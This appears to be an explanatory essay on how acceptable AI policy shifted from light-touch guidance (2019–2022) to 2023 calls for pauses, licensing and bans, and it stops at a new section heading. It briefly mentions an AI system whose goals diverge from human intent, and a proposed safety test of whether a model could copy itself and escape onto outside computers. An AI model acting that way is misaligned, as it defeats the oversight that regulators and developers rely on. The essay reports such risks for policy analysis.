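# How the Overton window on AI regulation has moved, from light-touch rules to calls for halting development

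## The Overton window and the range of positions on AI

The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that politicians can support at a given time without voters thinking them extreme. Joseph Overton, an American engineer turned policy analyst, developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Journalists and campaigners now apply the term to almost any subject where opinion seems to be moving, including the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2019 the United States and Britain mostly relied on existing law and voluntary guidance for AI developers. By late 2026 members of Congress had introduced bills to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. People use "Overton window" in two rather different senses, so the term has to be defined before one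 can judge how far the range of acceptable positions moved between those dates and what moved it.

### Overton's idea

Overton left little in writing about his idea, and Laura Marsh wrote in The New Republic in 2016 that he never committed it to paper. He did leave plans for a brochure and one scribbled sheet from a yellow legal pad, which his friend and colleague Joseph Lehman kept in a file cabinet. *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, a story on the Mackinac Center's news site, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes the brochure's design. Numbers from 0 to 100 would run down the side of the page, under a sliding piece of plastic with a slot that showed only 30 to 60. A reader who wanted a 20 percent tax rate would have to slide the plastic until the slot showed 20 to 50. Overton called this the "window of political possibilities". The Center began teaching it to other think tanks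 in 1998, and his colleagues put his name on it after he died in a plane crash in 2003. Most of what we know of the theory therefore comes from them, especially Lehman, who later became the Center's president.

Lehman's fullest explanation of the window, in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, starts from two observations. First, the possible policies on any subject can be ordered by how much government intervention they need. Tax rates, for example, run from zero to 100 percent, and putting them in order implies nothing about which rate is best. Overton, a libertarian, labeled the ends "less free" and "more free". Lehman (2009) explains that Overton drew the line vertically so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. Second, lawmakers want to keep their seats, so they cannot vote for whatever they like. A policy inside the window is "safe", meaning that supporting it does not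 put the lawmaker's reelection at risk. Lehman concedes that deciding exactly where the edges lie is a judgment call.

According to the theory, politicians rarely move the window themselves. Lehman wrote his 2009 article to correct the television host Glenn Beck, who had told viewers that they do. Lehman calls this "a rare and special case". In his account, social change comes before political change, which comes before policy, and lawmakers react to what the public will accept and then validate it. A politician who backs something outside the window either has the unusual ability to shift it alone or faces a very tough campaign. The Center's usual example is Prohibition. A social movement won a federal ban on alcohol but proved too weak to sustain it, and today virtually no politician would bring it back.

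The window helped the Center explain its work to donors. Lehman said in *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, a segment of the radio program On the Media, that the Center had been struggling to tell them what an organization with no vote in the legislature could achieve. Its answer was that lawmakers act only in the last stage of making policy, and think tanks do their work earlier. Russell (2006), the first essay on the window that the Center published for general readers, concluded that think tanks should educate the public and lawmakers rather than lobby directly, because a measure outside the window will fail however hard a group campaigns for it. Lehman accepts that a crisis can also move the window. He gives the example of COVID-19, when governments almost overnight imposed closures and travel bans that the public would not have tolerated a few weeks earlier.

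### The popular version

Many people now use the phrase to mean something else. In December 2015 the television host Rachel Maddow told her viewers that the way to move the window is to advocate "super-extreme positions", so that slightly less extreme ones begin to look moderate. The villain of Beck's 2010 thriller, also titled *The Overton Window*, uses much the same tactic. In 2018 the activist Sean McElwee, who wanted to abolish the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, told On the Media that once abolition became mainstream among Democrats, he would also demand reparations for detainees, and then look for something further left. Lehman, on the same program, called Maddow's version a misunderstanding and said the window is "not a negotiating technique."

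The columnist Matthew Yglesias attacked it at more length in 2021 in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, calling it a "mutant strain" of Overton's thought. His main objection is that it can cause a backlash. He argues that activists who called for abolishing the police made Democratic leaders want to avoid the whole subject, instead of making modest police reform look moderate. He grants that contrast sometimes works, as when Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign for single-payer health care made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan seem mild. But he thinks Sanders helped because single-payer is a perfectly reasonable idea that other countries already use.

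The two versions are closer than Lehman and Yglesias make them sound. According to Marsh, Overton thought it was a mistake to argue for small changes to an idea the public already accepts, and preferred to make a cogent case for a currently "unthinkable" one. Both versions therefore tell campaigners to be bold, but they differ on why boldness helps. In Overton's version, a bold demand persuades people, so support for it should rise. In Maddow's, it raises support for a milder proposal by contrast, even if nobody is persuaded of the demand itself. Polls and votes can show which is happening. If calls to halt AI development work in Overton's way, the public and then politicians should come to favor a halt. If they work by contrast, a halt should stay unpopular while milder rules, such as compulsory testing, gain support.

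### Other accounts of how policy changes

Political scientists have their own explanations, one of which also involves a window. John Kingdon's policy window, from his 1984 book on how issues reach the US federal agenda, is a moment in time, whereas Overton's is a range of positions. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes problems, solutions and politics as three separate streams. Attention shifts abruptly from one problem to another, specialists take years to refine a solution, and the national mood or the balance of power in Congress changes on its own schedule. Major change needs all three to come together, and most windows close before anyone has used them. Success often depends on "policy entrepreneurs", people who have a favorite solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) reports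 a common complaint that researchers apply these terms inconsistently, and a loose version of the theory can fit almost any story after the fact.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Kingdon included crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. He called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much an event will matter, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster*. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw enormous attention but seldom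 change the law. Accumulated experience of the same problem tends to do more to open a window than any single event.

The radical flank effect is the effect, helpful or harmful, that a movement's more extreme wing has on support for its moderates. It gives researchers a way to test the popular idea of the Overton window. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term, and according to Waging Nonviolence (2022) he found a helpful effect in donations to seven US civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about either a radical or a moderate activist group, then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. The second group won more support when the first used radical tactics,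 such as property destruction or violence, but the gain was small, with an average score of 73 against 69 in the experiment on the climate movement. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. This weakens the hope that calls to ban superintelligence will build support for milder bills, since the people making those calls have mostly relied on letters, petitions and legislation. Even the effect of tactics is in doubt. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint on an experiment with 8,001 French citizens, reports no benefit to moderates and a drop in support for climate policy.

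Salience is how much weight people give an issue, not which side they take. A voter may favor strict rules for AI but never think of them when voting. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Holly Elmore recalls that when she began organizing the campaign group PauseAI US, AI safety experts told her that a pause polled well but that the issue was not salient to the public. Three years later, she sees the idea "zooming through the Overton window". If salience is what counts, politicians' positions can move a long way while the balance of public opinion hardly changes.

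### A scale of positions on AI

Overton's method requires arranging policies along a line. For AI, seven steps, from the least restraint on developers to the most, cover most of what governments, companies and campaigners have proposed.

1. No new rules, and overriding those of others. White House officials have pressed for preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, in order to clear away state AI rules.
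2. Voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, lists practices that no company has to follow.
3. Duties to disclose. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.
4. Mandatory testing, with power to block a model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans in a poll about regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug.
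5. A legally slowed pace. The same poll included "slow, heavily regulated" development. A law could bring this about by, for instance, capping the yearly growth in the computing power that developers use for training.
6. A temporary pause. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter from the institute called on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
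7. A ban on superintelligence. The signatories of a 2025 statement called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

People usually mean steps 1 and 2 when they speak of light-touch regulation.

The numbering makes the positions look more orderly than they are. A ban on superintelligence sits at the far end, yet it may leave present AI untouched. The 2025 statement concerned only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent. It did not call for a pause or an end to building ordinary AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A politician could consistently sign it and vote against every disclosure rule for existing chatbots, and a company that sells today's models might find step 7 easier to live with than step 4. The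 bottom of the scale is also odd, because preemption uses federal power to reduce regulation. People don't treat the steps as alternatives, either. The Future of Life Institute's poll found majorities both for slow, regulated development and for an immediate pause on advanced AI, so many Americans must favor both.

An official act can also stop a model and still be hard to place on the scale. In June 2026 the White House used export controls that in effect shut down access to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Elmore counts this as a partial pause, which is reasonable if one looks only at the result. But export controls restrict where a technology may go, and a government can impose them on a model that has passed every safety test. The order is therefore good evidence that a government is able and willing to halt a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that politicians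 accept halting models because they are dangerous.

### What counts as mainstream

Since Lehman defines a safe policy by its effect on reelection, the best evidence about the window comes from politicians who could lose votes. Elmore treats it as a sign of mainstream acceptance that Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. But Romney had already left office, and the same words from a senator in a close race would be stronger evidence. Public statements can also understate support. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who discussed pausing AI with researchers, investors and politicians, found that too many of them would like progress toward human-level AI to stop but ask only for what seems feasible, because they fear that an extreme demand would damage their credibility. Some of the apparent movement in opinion may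 therefore be people saying publicly what they already thought.

A bill is stronger evidence than a speech, because a lawmaker has put their name to a text that opponents can quote. But a single member of Congress can file one, with little political risk if it has no prospect of a vote. Votes are better evidence, especially when they come from both parties and from members in competitive districts, though legislators sometimes vote for a measure they expect a governor or president to veto. Enactment is the strongest of these signs, but it does not guarantee lasting acceptance. Prohibition was law, and so were the COVID-19 closures, which the public accepted, in Lehman's words, "at least for a while". A policy is clearly inside the window when politicians who voted for it keep winning elections.

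Even when a position passes all of these tests, the window may have widened rather than shifted. Russell's account of school choice in Michigan shows the difference. In the 1980s the state's politicians could propose minor changes for homeschooling, but charter schools, which receive public money and run independently, were outside the window. The upper edge later rose until candidates could back charter schools without losing elections. Then the lower edge rose too, and it became unwise to push for restrictions on the freedoms parents had gained. The window had shifted because both edges rose; if only the upper edge had risen, it would have widened.

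For AI, step 1 therefore matters as much as steps 6 and 7. The window has widened if some politicians can call for a pause while others can still safely campaign against any new rules. It has shifted only if opposing all regulation has become politically risky. In 2016, Marsh argued that the Republican and Democratic bases each had their own window and that the country as a whole no longer had one. A national range can look wide merely because two narrow party ranges have moved apart, so it matters whether a position is safe in both parties or only in one.

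## Light-touch guidance in the United States and Britain, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and early 2023, a Republican White House, a Democratic White House and a Conservative government in Britain each set out a policy on AI. They disagreed about how much harm AI was doing, but none of them placed a new legal duty on the companies that build it. Four documents show where the mainstream lay in those years. Three came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The fourth, a British white paper, came out four months later but developed a proposal from the summer of 2022.

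### The 2019 order and the memo to agencies

President Donald Trump's executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on February 11, 2019, was mainly about helping the American AI industry. Trump told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and support training for workers. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". Only one section dealt with regulation. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and reviews their rules, 180 days to tell agencies how to approach AI in the industries they regulate. He also told OMB to look for ways to reduce barriers to using AI.

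The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took 21 months to produce its *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), publishing a draft in January 2020 and the final version that November. The memo, numbered M-21-06, covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform particular tasks, and only its use outside government. It created no new regulator. Instead, OMB's director, Russell Vought, used it to instruct the agencies that already regulated drugs, cars, banks and other fields on how to handle AI in those fields. His main instruction was to avoid anything that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He warned in particular against a "precautionary approach", meaning one that holds AI to such a high standard that society never gets its benefits.

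The memo has ten principles, among them public participation, fairness, transparency and safety, but its instructions on risk and cost had the most influence on whether an agency could justify a new rule. An agency first had to identify the problem and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or companies' own efforts, already dealt with it. It then had to compare the AI with whatever the AI would replace and estimate the costs and benefits of each option, including the cost of not using AI, in money where possible. Under the memo, if a program that reads X-rays missed some tumors, a regulator would ask whether the hospital would miss more without it. If so, the regulator's rules "presumably should permit that application". An agency was to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and even then Vought preferred rules that set a level of performance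 and left the technical design to companies.

He also listed what an agency could do if it decided against a rule. One option was nothing at all. Otherwise the agency could

- issue guidance for its own sector;
- run pilot programs, which might include waivers and exemptions from rules already in force;
- rely on voluntary standards that industry bodies had agreed on;
- promote voluntary frameworks and tools, such as those for safety or cybersecurity.

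This is step 2 on the scale of positions, voluntary guidance. Vought left room for step 3 by allowing compulsory disclosure in particular sectors, but he wanted agencies to check first whether existing law was enough. One passage is closer to step 1. In it, he reminded agencies that they could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stood in the way of a national market.

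When OMB published the draft, a reporter asked administration officials why they feared overregulation, and one pointed to cities and states, according to VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*. San Francisco had banned facial recognition by city agencies in May 2019, and several other cities had followed. The official complained that a city employee might now break the law by unlocking a government phone. So some American politicians were already banning a use of AI, but they were not trying to limit how capable the technology became.

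Critics thought the memo would discourage rules that the country needed. Knight (2020) made that point about the draft in WIRED, in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, which appeared as the Biden administration prepared to take office, gave a fuller assessment. It approved of regulating sector by sector and of giving riskier systems more attention, but objected that the ten principles worked as a checklist an agency had to complete before writing any new rule, while the memo had no comparable discussion of harm. Regulators already had work to do on medical devices that change after approval, on hiring software and on driverless cars. The small White House office that reviews new rules might also lack the expertise to judge them.

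### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Joe Biden's White House put the harm first. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, opens by counting the misuse of technology, data and automated systems among the "great challenges posed to democracy today". The Office, which advises the president on science, set out five principles:

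- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterward and accept that they may have to withhold or withdraw it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Designers should check whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.
- **Data privacy.** Developers should collect only the data they need and ask permission in terms people can understand.
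- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a mistake.

These principles applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to things like health care and credit, so even a crude formula for scoring tenants would qualify. The Office was worried about software being used to make decisions about people, whether or not the software was advanced.

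The Blueprint created no enforceable rights, so a person whom an algorithm unfairly refused a loan could not sue under it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described it in a legal disclaimer as a white paper to support the development of policy. In *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'*, the law firm Akin Gump thought it unlikely to lead to new enforceable rules, though agencies might draw on it. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* also raised doubt that a non-binding document would move Congress to act.

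The Blueprint is therefore hard to place by its wording alone. Publishing test results resembles step 3, and keeping a system off the market because it failed a test resembles step 4. But the developer would make that choice, and no official could force it. The Blueprint belongs at step 2 by legal effect, beside Trump's memo, though it takes a much darker view of the technology.

The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2022) collected praise for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, and from BSA, the software industry's trade group. The White House chose favorable comments, but BSA would have had little reason to applaud a document that threatened its members. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, called the document "an insult to both AI and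 the Bill of Rights" in *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* (2022). He argued that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already covered algorithms, and that officials who called AI dangerous would put graduates off working on it and help China. Although he firmly opposed special rules for AI, he wanted the administration to press Congress for a federal data protection law, which would have constrained AI companies along with everyone else.

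### Britain's "pro-innovation" white paper

British ministers also chose guidance, after a longer consultation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) traces the policy to the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI superpower, and to a July 2022 paper that proposed six principles for existing regulators to apply. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published on March 29, a week after the open letter calling for a pause, set out five: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last means that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision, but the government said it would not create new rights or routes for doing so at this stage.

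Existing regulators would interpret the principles in their own fields. The data protection, financial and medicines regulators would each issue guidance, and a team inside government would watch for gaps and new risks. Ministers rejected a separate AI regulator because the existing ones knew their industries and a new body covering every sector would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with them. They also wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They argued that a chatbot answering questions for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one helping with medical diagnosis.

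The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them once Parliament had time, but said they would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. The requirement would not have applied directly to AI companies.

The approach fitted foundation models poorly. These are general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that other companies adapt for many products. The government admitted that language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but decided that it would be "premature" to act on them. In a case study, it mentioned one possible measure, requiring developers to report models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. Computation is easier to monitor than data or talent. This was an early version of a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.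 The requirement would have moved Britain to step 3, but in March 2023 the government was only consulting on it. The white paper as a whole sits at step 2.

### The arguments for waiting

Defenders of these policies believed that governments did not yet know enough to write good rules, and that waiting would let regulators collect evidence first and then deal with specific problems. The British government noted that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models worked or what they could do, and that legal definitions could soon go out of date. It cited a review by its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, who had warned that rushed regulation would stifle innovation.

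They also thought that acting early would do harm. In *Trump Administration Outlines Approach to Regulating AI*, the conservative-leaning American Action Forum accepted that a limited approach would sometimes fail, but expected its benefits to outweigh the risks and said precaution would "unnecessarily chill" progress. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology officer, told reporters in 2020 that burdensome rules would also weaken democracies against authoritarian governments that use AI to track and imprison their citizens. British ministers worried more about small firms, since most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and many cannot afford both to study complicated rules and to build products.

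The third argument, which Castro made about the Blueprint, was that existing laws already applied to AI. The British white paper illustrates this with an imaginary insurer that uses AI to set prices. Data protection, equality and consumer law could all apply to the company, along with the Financial Services and Markets Act. But the white paper also uses the example to show a problem, because the company struggles to work out which rules matter and how to comply with them. Businesses had told the government that this patchwork of laws created uncertainty and slowed the adoption of AI. That weakens the claim that fewer new rules always mean more innovation, because companies can also hold back when they don't know what the law requires.

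The critics' strongest argument was that existing law had gaps, and the government had conceded some of them. It admitted, for example, that road safety law relies on licensing human drivers and so cannot handle cars that drive themselves. *Regulating AI in the UK*, a July 2023 briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, found others. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment, and oversight of schools and police was uneven. Many regulators lacked the power to make companies follow the principles, and they usually saw a product only once it was on sale or in use. They might therefore never reach the developer of the underlying model, and the business or public body that used the model could take the blame for its faults.

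The Institute's 18 recommendations included a legal duty on regulators, much more money for them, and mandatory reporting by developers of foundation models. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells noted in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that the Public Law Project and the Royal Statistical Society had also criticized the white paper as unambitious.

The two sides disagreed most about what kind of harm to expect. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when the first harms are small and a regulator can correct them, as with a biased hiring tool, but it is a poor plan when the first clear sign of danger might be a catastrophe. In 2023, however, neither the British government nor its main critics treated such a danger as the central problem.

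### What the four documents left out

None of the four documents proposes steps 5, 6 or 7, which are to slow AI development by law, pause it or ban superintelligence. Step 4 appears only in the Blueprint's advice that developers should be willing to withhold an unsafe system, and the Blueprint gives the state no power to make them do so. Stronger ideas existed elsewhere. The European Commission had proposed binding rules in 2021. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, had suggested that governments license private regulators to set standards and monitor companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House AI Principles a Boon for American Innovation* recommended their plan as a follow-up to Trump's guidance. But even the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for better oversight and enforcement, and did not call for stopping or slowing the technology.

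Official documents acknowledged the dangers that later led people to demand a halt, but policies to match those dangers became acceptable only years later. In an appendix to M-21-06, Vought wrote that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might "diverge from the underlying or original human intent", and concluded that existing ways of handling risk were still relevant. The British government listed existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) among the "high impact but low probability" risks that its central team would monitor. Neither warning led to a proposed restriction on developers.

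The British paper is the best evidence of where the window stood. The American documents came from the executive branch, which cannot pass a statute, so their lack of legal force is weak evidence of what Congress might have accepted. The British government had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons and could have legislated, but chose not to. Its critics mostly wanted duties one or two steps further along the scale. Ministers did not hold the position for long. By February 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) was crediting them with strengthening their "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI.

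## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the licensing debate of 2023

On March 29, 2023, the day the British government published its AI white paper, news organizations reported that prominent technologists wanted AI companies to stop training their most powerful models. Their open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). Until then, officials in Washington and London had mostly argued about whether guidance was enough. Over the next seven months, American politicians heard calls for a pause, an indefinite worldwide shutdown and licensing. In October, President Biden ordered the largest developers to report to the government.

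### What the pause letter asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute and its co-signers asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". They therefore asked for voluntary restraint first, and for step 6 on the scale of positions, a temporary pause, if that failed.

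The signers asked labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent experts auditing them. They also wanted lasting institutions, including an AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, and legal liability for harm. Most of those requests belong at steps 3 and 4, so a lawmaker could support them without supporting the pause. The signers quoted OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and argued that this point had already come.

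The pause letter did not explain how anyone would tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. On March 31, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4". Developers can measure a model's size before training it, although OpenAI had not published GPT-4's. The institute added that it was not asking developers to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

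The signers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. About 27,000 people had signed by mid-May, according to Gary Marcus, a psychologist, AI entrepreneur and fellow signer, and the total later passed 31,000. Not all signers supported the letter's exact terms. Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", as a way to draw attention to the problem, and that he would rather hold back the release of untested systems than stop research.

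OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its story. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his view to a Senate subcommittee in May, in a hearing that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*. He thought the letter's framing was wrong because safety depended on audits and on tests that a model must pass, not on a "calendar clock pause". He asked whether, if everyone stopped for six months, they would then stop for another six. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so his company was doing roughly what the signers wanted for the moment, while rejecting any obligation to do it. His question about a further pause was fair, because the signers expected safety protocols to exist by the end of the six months but had not said who would decide whether those protocols were good enough.

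Other critics objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data. Among them were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the first source cited in the letter's footnotes. No major lab announced a pause and no government imposed one, though pollsters soon found that more Americans supported the idea than opposed it. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

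### Yudkowsky's article and the White House briefing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers had asked for far too little. In his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argued that solving the safety of superhuman AI could take at least 30 years, and that nobody would get a second try after a failure. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of specialized chips used to train AI models, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

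He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His proposal goes further than step 7 because it would also stop the training of ordinary large models.

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at the White House press briefing on March 30. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signers wished. She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to a "comprehensive process" already underway. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter from the room and from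 Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again and called the warning "pretty dramatic".

The transcript doesn't fully support the comparison one reader of Yudkowsky's article made between the clip and *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials brush aside news of an approaching comet. Jean-Pierre was laughing at least partly at Doocy's delivery, which she remarked on, and she told him that the administration was taking AI "very seriously" and understood the signers' concerns. But she never had to give a reason for rejecting a worldwide shutdown, and Doocy introduced the idea as something that sounded crazy. More than 24 hours later, the National Security Council, to which she had referred the network, had still sent no comment on a moratorium, Fox News reported in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. In March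 2023 a worldwide halt was so far outside the Overton window that officials had no need to oppose it.

People who already worried about AI disagreed over whether the article helped. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with them, one reader had shown it to four friends outside the field. One favored drastically slowing AI development, while another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Some forum members feared that talk of airstrikes would damage the whole cause's credibility, while another wondered whether "breaking the Overton Window" might be worth that damage. Four friends are a very small sample, but the quoted responses suggest that some people accept that AI is dangerous without accepting Yudkowsky's remedy.

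Five days after the briefing, Biden said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors*). Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*). He asked Congress to pass a data privacy law.

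### The extinction statement

In May the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a version of the fear that had drawn laughter in March. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

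The organizers of the extinction statement said they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window". They explained in a short preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe dangers of AI. The one-sentence statement made this easier because signing it committed nobody to a policy. Altman signed it two weeks after telling senators that the pause letter was mistaken, and Bengio signed both documents.

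The extinction statement shows that a chief executive or senior scientist could now worry about extinction in public and remain respectable. Its signers had not agreed on what governments should do. A person could sign it and favor anything from voluntary guidance to a ban, so it can't be placed on the scale of positions. The statement also shows how fast the respectable vocabulary was changing. At the Senate hearing on May 16, two weeks before the statement, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

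### Altman's licensing proposal

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired that hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He opened it with a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. He told the three witnesses, Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM, that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

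Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted three things.

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the license away.
2. The agency would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
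3. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

This is step 4, mandatory testing with power to block a model. Altman limited it to future systems much more capable than GPT-4 and wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects. He said the easiest way to set the threshold was by the amount of computation used in training. He preferred to test a model's abilities, such as whether it could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, because he thought this would be more accurate.

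The idea attracted senators of both parties. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody may generate without a license, and said that Congress should create an agency "more nimble and smarter" than itself. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission. The law firm Pillsbury also listed Cory Booker and Dick Durbin among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Marcus wanted an agency that would review safety, as the Food and Drug Administration does, before any company released a system to 100 million people, and that could recall products afterward.

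IBM's Montgomery opposed a new agency. She argued for "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, much as the British white paper proposed. Graham found it hard to believe that she wanted no agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Under pressure she conceded that some tools might need a license, and she later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized monitoring body.

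Reaction outside the Senate was also split. BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) described disdain from some people and applause from other AI experts. The most obvious suspicion about Altman's plan was that an established company gains from rules its rivals cannot afford to follow. Marcus raised this concern at the hearing, though he supported an agency. Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. That would protect small startups, but one that caught up with OpenAI would need permission from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

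Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted agencies altogether because he thought the industries they regulate usually capture them. He preferred to let people sue AI companies for harm. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade. Blumenthal did not oppose an agency, but he warned the witnesses that if it lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

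In May 2023, senators from both parties could safely praise licensing, but the pause fared much worse at the same hearing. Hawley was the only senator to speak up for it, asking Montgomery whether it would give people time to write safety standards. She doubted that it was practical. The two Democrats who commented on a pause dismissed it as impossible. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that foreign adversaries would keep going, and Booker, of New Jersey, said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic.

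### How the industry framed the choice

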